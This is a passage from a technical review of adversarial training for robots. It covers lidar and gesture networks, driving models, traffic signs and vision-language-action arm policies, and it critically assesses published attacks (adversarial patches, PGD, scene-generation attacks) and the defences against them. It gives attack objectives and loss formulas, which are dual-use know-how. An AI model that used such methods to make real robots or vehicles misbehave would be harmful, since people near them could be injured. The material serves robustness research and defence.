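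The lidar trials fit the theory fairly well. The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while moving forward, close to the situations that the rule covers, and levels 2 and 3 failed in every scenario where level 1 failed. The evidence from the gestures is weaker. The researchers call those errors transient because they were spread over all the scenarios, but a network that is wrong on 28% of validation pictures will make errors in every scenario anyway. To show that an error is transient, they needed to check the network's labels for almost identical pictures.

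### What seven scenarios can show

Seven scenarios are too few to detect moderate differences. If two lidar networks were equally good, a difference as large as 7 against 5 completed scenarios would arise by chance nearly half the time, and one as large as 7 against 4 about a fifth of the time. Only the complete failure at level 3 is clearly too large a difference to be chance. The difference between 2 and 18 misread gestures is also too large to be chance if the errors are independent. But the researchers report only one network for each budget, and another training run might have produced a different result.

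No scenario included an attacker, so the trials measured how much adversarial training reduces performance in ordinary use, but not how much it helps under attack. This is the right test for a robot that nobody will attack, and standard training performed better in it. Comparing the two methods for a robot in a public place would also require trials with an attacker.

### The 2022 follow-up

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models to test whether larger networks and newer training methods changed the result. They tried wider networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation.

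One task was driving in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded data. The network predicts from camera images how sharply the road ahead curves, so it outputs a number instead of a label. The researchers trained networks on summer and winter recordings, using iterated FGSM with budgets from 0 to 8. They ran each network 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions, and counted a run as a crash when the car left the road.

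Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the networks adversarially trained with large perturbation budgets could drive safely, although the widest convolutional network and the vision transformer performed better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving considerably worse in autumn and at night, conditions that the training recordings did not include.

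The autumn result is evidence against using small pixel perturbations to prepare networks for unfamiliar conditions in general. Autumn changes the colour of whole regions by far more than the 8 brightness steps allowed in training. Adversarial training did reduce errors in artificial bad weather in the AdvProp experiments, but those networks had ImageNet's large training set and separate normalisation layers for clean images. Nobody attacked the simulated car either, so these runs again measured only the performance lost through adversarial training, not any protection it gave against attacks.

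For the gesture task, the researchers retrained all layers instead of the last few and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also photographed 459 new test pictures under conditions resembling the robot's real use, with no link in time or place to the training data. Some of the results, with the spread over the five runs:

| Network and training | Accuracy under attack, budget 8 | Clean accuracy on new pictures |
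|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 2.3% | 93.5 ± 3.8% |
| ResNet50, budget 2 | 55.3% | 76.0 ± 2.5% |
| ResNet101, budget 8 | 43.9% | 41.7 ± 0.0% |
| ViT-Small, standard | 0.8% | 94.1 ± 2.1% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 20.8% | 85.9 ± 2.5% |
| ViT-Large, budget 1 | 35.3% | 89.9 ± 3.6% |
| ViT-Large, budget 2 | 67.1% | 89.6 ± 3.2% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8 | 58.0% | 47.2 ± 9.8% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8 with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9 ± 3.1% |

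The ResNet101 almost certainly labelled every picture "idle", since 41.4% of the new pictures show no command. If so, a robot using this network would never switch on, and the network's 43.9% accuracy under attack doesn't show robustness, because an attack can't change the output of a classifier that gives every picture the same label.

ViT-Large, by contrast, did slightly better on clean pictures after adversarial training with weight perturbation and a budget of 8 than after standard training. Budgets of 1 and 2 without weight perturbation also helped. The gains of 3 to 4 points are at most about twice their standard error, so they could be chance. They may also have occurred because adversarial training penalizes steep slopes, which would reduce overfitting. ViT-Large probably overfitted under standard training, since it has 304 million weights and had only about 1,800 training pictures.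 The much smaller ViT-Small reached 94.1% with standard training, which is still the best clean result.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness, but this depends on how often attacks occur. Switching from the standard ViT-Small to the best robust network lowers clean accuracy by 5.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 88.9 points. By the break-even formula for attacked images, the switch is worthwhile if more than about one image in 18 is adversarial, or one in 170 if an error under attack is ten times as harmful. A warehouse robot will probably never see that many adversarial images, but a robot that strangers can approach might, because a patch stays in view for many images.

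The gain of 88.9 points is probably too high. The researchers measured accuracy under attack on images from the original collection, not the new ones, and used only iterated FGSM. As printed, their formula for this attack replaces the perturbation at every step instead of adding to it, so after k steps no pixel would have changed by more than ε/k. This may be only a printing error, but if the code follows the formula, the attack was much weaker than a budget of 8 suggests. AutoAttack would be a better basis for the comparison.

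The researchers also require a validation accuracy above 90% for acceptable behaviour, based on the 2021 robot trials. Those trials tested networks with accuracies of 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 71.9% and 92.8%. The follow-up included no new robot trials.

The lidar results changed little. The widest network, with 5.7 million weights, reached a validation accuracy of 85.2% with standard training, 78.7% at safety level 1, 78.5% at level 2 and 53.9% at level 3. Widening the network raised accuracy by a few points at most, while stronger weight decay and a smoother activation function mostly made safety-domain training worse.

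### Searching for scenes that are hard to drive in

In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, Agarwal and Chinchali (2022) search for whole scenes that make the robot move badly, rather than making small changes to pixels. Their system uses a network that turns an image into waypoints, the positions the robot should pass through. A conventional controller then follows the waypoints while minimizing an objective J, which grows with motor effort and distance from the planned path.

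A generative network draws each scene from a short list of numbers v, which might describe the position of obstacles or the lighting. The search changes this list to v̄ so as to minimise

$$-J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\|\bar v - v\|_2^2$$

The first term steers the search toward scenes with a high control cost, and the second keeps them close to the original. The gradient passes back through the controller, the waypoint network and the generator, so the search tends to find errors that disturb the movement. If an obstacle moves, the old waypoints may no longer be correct, so a conventional path planner computes new ones. Training then proceeds as usual on both the original and new scenes.

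In one experiment, a simulated aircraft with a camera on its wing taxied along a runway. The network was trained on afternoon images and tested at night. Training on adversarial scenes reduced the control cost by 36.2% compared with training on random changes of brightness, contrast and blur. In a simple obstacle course with larger obstacles than in training, the reduction was 33.6%. The robot hit an obstacle in 585 of 2,200 such scenes after standard training, 489 after training with random changes and 422 after training on adversarial scenes. On ordinary scenes, the figures were 389, 321 and 334, so random changes were slightly better.

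The runway comparison favours the adversarial method because its generator was trained on night pictures, which the random changes could not use. The waypoint network had not been trained on any, but an engineer with labelled night pictures could also add them directly to its training set. The obstacle course is therefore the fairer comparison, though also the most artificial. Agarwal and Chinchali compared their method with standard training, more ordinary data, random changes and CURL, a method that learns features from augmented pictures. They did not compare it with FGSM or PGD training, so the results don't show that changing scenes works better than changing pixels. All the tests took place in simulation.

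### Hard cases for a classifier

Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation* that retraining on difficult inputs raised accuracy by more than 12%. They cut individual objects, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, out of lidar recordings of road traffic and trained a network to sort them into nine classes. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for small changes to these objects that made the network uncertain or wrong. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with some of its units switched off at random and comparing the outputs.

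In the best of the 16 settings that Unal and colleagues tested, retraining raised accuracy from about 62% to 73%. The average gain was 4.1 points, but accuracy fell in four settings, including one where it fell by 9.4 points. The accuracy of a different network, designed for lidar data, rose from about 85% to 96%. They compared each retrained network only with the version before retraining, not with one trained on random noise. They also seem to have duplicated rare objects before dividing the data, in which case copies of the same object could be in both the training and test sets. They did not use either network to drive a vehicle.

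Kumar (2022), in *Applying adversarial networks to increase the data efficiency and reliability*, put a classifier on a small car that drove around a track and read signs. Kumar used a network to generate realistic perturbations that fooled the classifier, then trained the classifier on the results. Accuracy on the car rose by 18%, and a simulated car drove for 30 minutes without a collision. Thirty minutes is a short test, because a car that collides once every ten minutes on average would still finish it without a collision about one time in twenty.

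*Improving Learning in a Mobile Robot using Adversarial Training* (Flyr and Parsons, 2020) uses "adversarial" to refer to a generative adversarial network, which produces additional training data by competing with a second network. The robot improved, but the data were not designed to make its controller fail, so the result does not show whether training on such inputs helps.

### Hostile traffic

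Other studies change the behaviour of surrounding cars rather than the image. *ARC* (2021) first trained a driving policy by imitation, then trained it against agents that tried to cause dangerous situations. An additional loss kept the policy close to its original behaviour. The policy became more robust against five newly trained adversaries and drove about as well as before in ordinary traffic. This required training against several different adversaries in parallel, much as a pool of patches works better than a single patch.

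*CAT* (2023) applies adversarial training to recorded traffic scenes by giving another vehicle a dangerous but plausible path. The tests used 100 scenes in simulation, none with hostile pedestrians or cyclists. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares a newer generator with CAT in normal driving. The policy trained with the newer generator completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for the policy trained with CAT, and drove faster. The collision rates were 0.16 and 0.18, each with a spread of 0.05, so this difference may be due to chance.

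These gains in ordinary driving are consistent with the losses that Lechner and colleagues found. A car cutting in is a rare but real event with a correct response, so training on it adds useful experience, whereas a worst-case pixel pattern almost never occurs by accident. Training against hostile traffic also gives no protection against a sticker on a sign, because the policy is never trained on misleading images.

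*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests camera-based driving models in a closed loop with adversarial traffic. A simulator moves the cars, and a generative network turns each situation into realistic camera images for the driving model. The model then sends its planned path back to the simulator. Two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, did worse when the surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

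### Signs and drones in 2025

Recent work on traffic signs has moved towards perturbations that could occur naturally. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) searches for patterns of damage, like those on an old sign, that make a classifier misread the sign. Training on these damaged signs improved accuracy on both damaged and clean signs. This resembles the gains from adversarial scenes more than the losses from pixel noise, perhaps because real old signs look like this. Training on random damage might have helped as much. The researchers also printed a speed limit sign with and without the damage and photographed it with a phone from several distances and angles. The damage still misled the classifier.

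Physical tests of adversarial road signs remain small in scale. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along a sign's edge. Its physical tests used signs printed on A4 paper, some of them photographed from half a metre. If the sign fills the width of the sheet, this is like seeing a 60-centimetre sign from 1.4 metres, and a car should react well before it gets that close. The attack also worked at other distances and angles, but as with the stop-sign stickers of 2017, the classifier was not connected to a brake.

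Two studies train drone flight controllers, rather than image classifiers, to avoid other aircraft under PGD attacks. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) gradually raises the attack budget during training. The same schedule might help a classifier that fails to learn at the full budget, as the gesture network did. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), adversarially trained controllers earned lower rewards over 100 test flights than a system that switches between several controllers, but their number of conflicts with other aircraft varied less.

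### Attacks on complete driving systems

Since 2022, researchers have attacked much larger driving models and have more often measured the effect on driving. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested LMDrive, a model that drives from camera pictures and language instructions, in the CARLA simulator. Altering the camera pictures every 50 frames lowered its driving score by 18.87% on average, compared with 6.78% for other attacks.

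*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate several possible paths and pick the one with the best score. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded against every planner tested and lowered their driving scores by 39.8% to 80.1%. An earlier attack with the same budget and PGD loop lowered them by only 16% to 34%. The earlier attack raised the planner's training loss, while the new one pushes the planned path towards excessive speed, the edge of the road or sudden braking. An engineer who tests a planner only by attacking its training loss may therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

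A fooled network doesn't always lead to a wrong movement. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attack made one agent's network predict a left turn, but rules based on GPS kept the car on its route. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) builds a defence into the steps that follow the network. It estimates how uncertain the lane detection of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, becomes under attack, and redesigns the system's planning and control to allow for that uncertainty. The modified system performed 55% to 90% better than the original. Such a change doesn't reduce the network's accuracy on clean images, though a more cautious controller may react more slowly to a real bend.

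*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) also tests OpenPilot and LMDrive, measuring how misleading road scenes affect their final driving decisions in CARLA. Unlike lane detection accuracy, this measure excludes errors that the rest of the system corrects.

Robust training for vehicles has advanced less visibly than attacks have. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception and eight examples of robust training. Its definition of "adversarial training" includes training against natural disturbances, and three of the eight examples are detectors trained for fog or haze. Another trains lane detection against adversarial perturbations in a driving simulator. The only other test material for the eight examples is image collections.

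Two of the eight adversarially fine-tune the image encoder of CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and their captions, so that classifiers built on it gain some robustness. This could help with a problem in the 2021 gesture trials, because an engineer with 1,825 gesture pictures could retrain only the last layers without relying on fragile earlier ones. New trials would have to test whether the robot misclassifies fewer gestures, and they should include somebody holding an adversarial patch in front of the camera.

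## Results on robot arms guided by cameras

Many recent studies of robust training use robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into movements. In several of these studies, robust training barely lowered performance on unaltered images, unlike in the gesture trials with the wheeled robot.

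### Movements as labels

Some VLA policies are classifiers. OpenVLA divides the range of each component of a movement, such as the sideways motion of the gripper, into small intervals and assigns an action token to each interval. The network scores the tokens and picks one for each component in turn, and it is trained with the cross-entropy loss. Neighbouring tokens mean almost the same thing, unlike image classes such as "pedestrian" and "tree". If each interval were a millimetre wide, choosing the next token would move the gripper a millimetre too far, and choosing one 50 places away would move it five centimetres too far.

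Other policies output continuous values. π0 turns random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements, and its training minimises a squared error. This makes little difference to PGD, which needs only a loss with a usable gradient.

| Policy | Output |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Action tokens (classification) |
| π0-FAST | Action tokens (classification) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous values, eight movements at a time |
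| π0 | Continuous values, several movements at a time |
| SmolVLA and π0.5 | Continuous values, 50 movements at a time |

Most results below come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Success is the share of runs in which the arm completes its task. π0 and π0-FAST share the same vision-language network, but π0 outputs continuous actions and π0-FAST outputs tokens, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how the form of the output affects robustness. Neither form is clearly more robust. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that average success under 17 kinds of disturbance was 5.1 points higher for π0. But *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the camera was moved, π0-FAST succeeded in 66.4% of runs and π0 in only 15.8%.

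### A patch aimed at the image encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack the image encoder, which both kinds of policy have. It divides the picture into N tiles and turns each one into a list of numbers p<sub>i</sub>, called an embedding. A text encoder does the same for the M pieces of the instruction, giving w<sub>j</sub>. The embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) looks for a patch that changes the tile embeddings from p<sub>i</sub> to p′<sub>i</sub> so as to raise two losses:

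$$L_{patch} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_j)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{align} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

Here cos is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, and τ is a constant. The first loss is high when a tile's old embedding is no more similar to its new one than to the other tiles' embeddings. The second measures how much the patch changes the match between picture and instruction. If the patch lowers the similarity between the tile showing the bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.30 to 0.05, that pair adds 0.25 to the sum. The paper prints the two formulas under each other's headings. The attack weights the first loss 0.8 and the second 0.2, and follows the gradient for up to 50,000 steps over many images. It needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the policy.

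The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of its area. It made OpenVLA fail every run in all four task groups, compared with an average success rate of 74.7% without a patch. A patch of random noise lowered the success rate to 53.3%, so part of the drop comes from having any such patch in view.

### Fine-tuning only the encoder

The matching defence retrains the encoder E and leaves the rest of the policy alone. With E<sub>0</sub> for the original encoder, v for an image and v ⊕ δ for the same image with a patch, it minimises

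$$\tfrac12\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images unchanged. The second pulls the embeddings of patched images towards those of the clean originals. For each batch, the program improves the patch by one gradient step and then updates the encoder. Every 1,000 batches, it starts again with a patch of random colours. No step requires the correct movement, so unlabelled camera images would be enough.

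After this training, OpenVLA succeeded in 34.2% of runs under EDPA, and its success rate without a patch fell by only 1.5 points, to 73.3%. Its success rate with a random patch rose to 72.9%. Under two older attacks that target the robot's movements directly, it succeeded in 21.7% and 38.6% of runs.

The encoder cannot satisfy the second term when the patch hides an object the robot needs, because it would have to describe what the camera can't see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder. The training patches also have a limitation, since they all start from random colours. In experiments by Metzen and colleagues, patches that started from photographs beat a defence trained in a similar way, so a test of this encoder should include patches of that kind.

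### Two cameras and re-optimised patches

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the defence to OpenVLA-OFT, which uses one camera facing the workspace and another on the arm's wrist. They also tested whether a policy could take over the weight change that the defence had produced on other tasks. Each figure comes from 500 runs:

| Task group and defence | No patch | Patches made for the undefended policy | Patches re-optimised for the tested policy |
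|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, none | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, fine-tuned encoder | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, change from other tasks | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, none | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, fine-tuned encoder | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, change from other tasks | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

The last column applies to an attacker who can obtain the new weights. On Long, re-optimising the patches halves the fine-tuned policy's success rate, so the 85.2% is a poor guide to how the policy would perform against such an attacker. The difference between 43.8% and 46.6% could be due to chance.

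These patches cover both cameras. On Goal, the undefended policy still had a success rate of 88.8% with a patch on the workspace camera alone, and 61.4% with one on the wrist camera alone. Fei and colleagues found that policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs when the workspace camera was blacked out. A test that attacks only one camera can therefore make a policy look robust because the policy can still use the other one.

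Zhang and colleagues also report much better results for the fine-tuned OpenVLA under EDPA than Xu and colleagues: 60.4% instead of 26.1% on Goal, and 27.6% instead of 8.8% on Long. They don't explain the difference. It is far larger than chance would produce, which suggests that the outcome depends on details of the training or test.

### Moving a defence to another task

Let θ<sub>i</sub> be the encoder weights of a policy for task group i, and θ<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup> the weights after adversarial fine-tuning. The method computes the weight changes for M source groups, averages them, and rescales the average to their mean length:

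$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^R - \theta_i, \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac1M\sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_{SN} = \frac{\tfrac1M\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|_2}{\|\bar\Delta\|_2}\;\bar\Delta$$

The new policy's encoder then uses the weights θ<sub>T</sub> + Δ<sub>SN</sub>, where θ<sub>T</sub> are its weights before the addition. This requires no adversarial images or training steps for the new task. The two encoders must have the same architecture and starting weights, since otherwise the entries of Δ<sub>SN</sub> would correspond to unrelated parts of the network.

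Rescaling is necessary because averaging shortens changes that point in different directions. For example, the average of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 has length 0.71. The changes from Spatial and Object were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09. Their mean length was 10.6, but their average had a length of 7.8, so the method multiplied the average by 1.35.

With the original patches on Goal, the change from Spatial alone gave 87.2% success, the plain average 76.6% and the rescaled average 95.4%. Multiplying the average by 1.25 gave 91.8%, by 1.41 gave 93.6%, and by 2 gave 74.2%. Clean success fell from 97.2% to 94.6% with the plain average, returned to 97.2% at a factor of 1.35, and dropped to 86.4% at a factor of 2. It's hard to see why a larger step in the same direction should do less harm than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per setting, so somebody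 should repeat the fine-tuning before anyone relies on this peak.

If the source defences already exist, the method saves 50,000 training steps for each new task. On the Long task suite, it raised π0's success rate under the EDPA attack from 32.8% to 71.4%, but lowered its success rate without an attack by 5.2 points, more than twice the loss from fine-tuning.

### A different attack and a real arm

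The fine-tuned encoder gave almost no protection against another patch attack, attention-guided semantic disruption (AGSD). OpenVLA's success rate on Goal was 60.4% under EDPA but 2.8% under AGSD, and on Long it was 27.6% under EDPA but 1.0% under AGSD. The gap also appeared when the weight change from fine-tuning was transferred to another task. With a different fine-tuning method, SARF, success under AGSD was 73.0% on Goal and 43.2% on Long. SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, by several of the same researchers, so an attack from another group would be a fairer test of SARF.

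Zhang and colleagues then printed EDPA patches and placed them in front of a PiPER arm running π0 with two cameras. The arm picked and placed objects, opened a drawer, stacked cubes and carried out a longer task, 100 times each under every condition. The undefended policy succeeded in 68.0% of trials without a patch and 20.3% with one. With the patch present, the policy succeeded in 45.8% of trials when defended by a weight change taken from other tasks, and in 48.5% when defended by fine-tuning on the task itself. Both improvements over the undefended policy are far too large to be chance, but the difference between the two defences could be chance.

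These trials have no control with a random patch, so some of the drop from 68.0% may be due to the paper patch blocking the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the defended policies succeed without a patch, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the defence lowers success on the real arm when there is no attack. They describe no re-optimised patches for the real arm.

### RobustVLA and the choice of disturbance

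Guo and colleagues train for a wider range of disturbances, 17 in all: five affect the executed movements, six the camera image, three the surroundings and three the wording of the instruction. For movements, they use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the change, at most 0.03 per component, that most increases π0's training loss, and train on the changed movements together with the clean data. For OpenVLA, they change the movement before converting it to tokens and allow only the correct token and its neighbours.

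For disturbances of the input, the program picks one kind per training step, as a gambler might choose among slot machines. It selects the kind i with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the recent rise in loss that this kind caused, n the number of steps so far and n<sub>i</sub> the number of times the program has chosen it. With α = 1, a kind that the program has chosen 25 times in 100 steps gets a bonus of 0.43, and one it has chosen 4 times gets 1.07. Harmful disturbances therefore come up often, and neglected ones get another try. On top of the chosen disturbance, three PGD steps change the image by up to 8/255. The printed pseudocode updates the choice with the loss multiplied by −1, which would favour the least harmful disturbances. An engineer should follow the definition in the text.

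Some of the results for π0 on LIBERO:

| Disturbance | Standard π0 | Disturbances drawn at random | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 92.7% |
| Gaussian noise in the movements | 31.4% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| Pushes against the arm | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

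Choosing input disturbances at random did not improve the average, because gains on camera noise were offset by losses elsewhere. Without the selection rule, the full method averaged 69.3%, so the rule accounts for about half of its gain. The policy is still weakest against errors in the movements. The 17 tests measure how well it copes with a worn or badly lit machine. None includes a patch or a gradient attack, so they don't show whether the policy resists an attacker.

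Guo and colleagues trained each method on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks on a real FR5 arm. Every method succeeded in all undisturbed trials. Under disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. On the first task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials and π0 in 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, these rates rose to 95.0% and 65.0%, so collecting more ordinary data narrowed the gap by almost half.

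### STRONG-VLA and training in stages

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) chooses disturbances by difficulty instead of by loss. It defines 28 kinds, 12 for the instruction and 16 for the image, and scores the severity of most from 0 to 1. An occlusion's score, for example, is the share of the image it covers. Training starts with mild disturbances to the instruction, makes them more severe in three phases, and repeats this with images. A second stage then uses only clean data. This is scheduled data augmentation rather than adversarial training, because the method does not use gradients to find harmful inputs.

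Training in stages raised OpenVLA's average success from 47.1% to 68.1% under the text disturbances used in training, and from 47.0% to 51.3% under the image disturbances used in training. Under new image disturbances, average success stayed at about 68.6%. Mixing clean and disturbed data in a single stage gave 65.6%, 51.1% and 67.4% respectively, so using separate stages contributes very little for images.

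Protection also depended on the strength of the noise. OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0% of runs with the noise level that Xie and colleagues chose, but in 1.0% with the much stronger noise from Guo and colleagues' benchmark, where RobustVLA succeeded in 60.9%. With changed colours, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 69.3% of runs and RobustVLA in 38.1%.

The trials on a real AIRBOT arm used OpenVLA-OFT, with ten runs per condition. Over two tasks and three image disturbances, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. Without disturbances, successes stayed at 10 out of 10 on one task and fell from 8 to 6 out of 10 on the other, but ten runs are too few to tell whether that fall is real.

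### Policies that stop using colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for the height, beam angle, colour and brightness of a spotlight that most disrupts a simulated arm. The most disruptive spotlight cut SmolVLA's success rate to zero in three task groups, from between 58.4% and 89.4%. Training on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness seemed to solve the problem, because success rates with and without the spotlight then differed by no more than about three percentage points.

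The original policy almost always failed when all colour was removed from the test images, but the retrained one did as well as it had in colour, scoring 90.5% on Object compared with 89.8%. The retraining had taught it to do without colour, and hardly any LIBERO task requires colour to tell objects apart.

A real arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed, in 80 trials per condition:

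| Training of SmolVLA | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight | Wrong ball, normal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 78.8% | 21.3% | 2 of 80 |
| All properties changed | 48.8% | 37.5% | 37 of 80 |
| All except hue changed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0 of 80 |

In normal light, the policy trained with full colour changes took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, which is about chance. Watanabe and colleagues had frozen SmolVLA's image encoder, so the colour information still reached the later layers. Those layers learned not to use it, which a test of the encoder alone would not have shown.

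Keeping the hue fixed during training solved the problem for SmolVLA. It helped less with π0.5, which succeeded in 47.5% of the normal-light trials before this training and 51.3% after it. π0.5 mostly failed by taking the wrong ball, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original training is the cause. They present their method as adversarial training, but they draw the changes at random because searching for the worst ones would take too much computation.

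Policies can also ignore their instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on Object hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. A policy that ignores its instruction is unaffected by a garbled one. This may inflate the text results of RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA on LIBERO, but nobody has tested by how much.

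Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, propose a score that exposes such cases. They pair changes that should leave the movement alone, such as an object beside the arm's path, with changes that should alter it, such as naming another object. If R is the size of the unwanted response, relative to a normal movement, and S the share of the required change that the policy makes, both limited to the range from 0 to 1, then

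$$\text{score} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores zero. In trials on a real arm, a distracting object diverted the gripper 68% of the time with the wrist camera and 12% of the time without it. But removing the camera also reduced how often the arm selected the instructed object, from 88% to 48%. Training with generic noise and dropped inputs raised success from 42% to 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

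### Failures that outlast the patch

A patch can also do harm after it's removed, because the arm has already moved somewhere it shouldn't be. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Patch Removal*, using OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. They removed an EDPA patch about two seconds after it began to affect the arm's movements, then counted how often the policy still completed its task in the remaining time.

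A low rate could have other causes, so they restarted the same episodes from states that other disturbances had produced. One control used a patch of random colours. Another added a random error to each predicted movement, with the same average size as the shifts measured under the adversarial patch. A third used errors of that size but kept their direction fixed for the whole episode.

| Disturbance before removal | Long | Goal |
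|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Matched errors, fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Matched errors, random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Blocked vision, the size of the errors and a constant direction therefore don't explain the difference, even though successive errors under the adversarial patch point in similar directions. Wu and colleagues have not identified the cause. They also found a lasting effect in OpenVLA, which uses action tokens, but compared it only with a random patch. No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ran out of time. Some of these arms might have finished with more time, but the experiment didn't test this.

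This limits what a detector can achieve. In another test, the patch stayed in view and the program switched to an adversarially trained version of the policy after a delay. On Long, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the switch came after 0.4 seconds, but only to 20.5% when it came after two seconds. On Goal, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% and 39.3% with the same delays. Training on states that an attack had produced worked no better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on patched demonstrations. Running the robust policy from the start avoids the delay, and without a patch it succeeded about as often as the original policy.

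### Why the clean cost is smaller

Fine-tuning the encoder lowered clean success by 0.6 to 2.8 points in the three policies that Zhang and colleagues tested, and RobustVLA lowered π0's by half a point. The gesture classifier on the wheeled robot lost 26.5 points of validation accuracy with a perturbation budget of only 2 brightness steps. No experiment has trained both kinds of system in the same way, so every explanation for the difference is partly a guess.

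The most plausible explanation is that the newer methods keep clean images in the training. Half of the encoder's loss penalizes changes to its embeddings of clean images, and RobustVLA keeps π0's original loss, while the gesture classifier was trained only on altered images. STRONG-VLA's results partly support this explanation. Its loss on clean data was 0.271 after the disturbed stage and 0.013 after the clean stage, and the researchers report that skipping the clean stage often reduced clean success. However, the finished policy succeeded one point less often than the original OpenVLA, even though OpenVLA's clean loss was far higher, at 0.257.

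The small area of the patch may also help, since it leaves 95% of the picture unaltered. This can't be the whole reason, because RobustVLA changes every pixel by up to 8 steps. The use of large pretrained networks may also contribute, which would be consistent with the smaller losses of large networks in the AdvProp experiments. None of the robot arm studies varied only the size of the network, so this is untested.

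Part of the difference may come from how performance is measured. An arm that moves slightly wrongly can correct itself and still complete its task, while a wrong label always counts as an error. LIBERO's test scenes also closely resemble its training scenes. Fei and colleagues found that modest changes to the camera position or the arm's starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30%, which suggests that policies partly memorise where things are. The colour experiment shows that such a benchmark can miss large effects. Full colour changes lowered SmolVLA's score by 1.8 points on Spatial in simulation, but by 30 points when a real arm had to choose between two balls.

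If fine-tuning reduces success on unattacked runs as little as it did in simulation, the break-even formula implies that it is worthwhile for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal once more than one run in 80 is under attack. This assumes re-optimised patches and equally harmful failures. If fine-tuning instead reduced unattacked success by 10 points on a particular robot's tasks, the threshold would rise to about one run in seven.

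## Results in factory inspection and process control

The studies of factory inspection stop earlier than those on robot arms. Researchers attacked stored pictures and counted wrong labels, but no ejector moved.

### Soothers, shaver caps and printed logos

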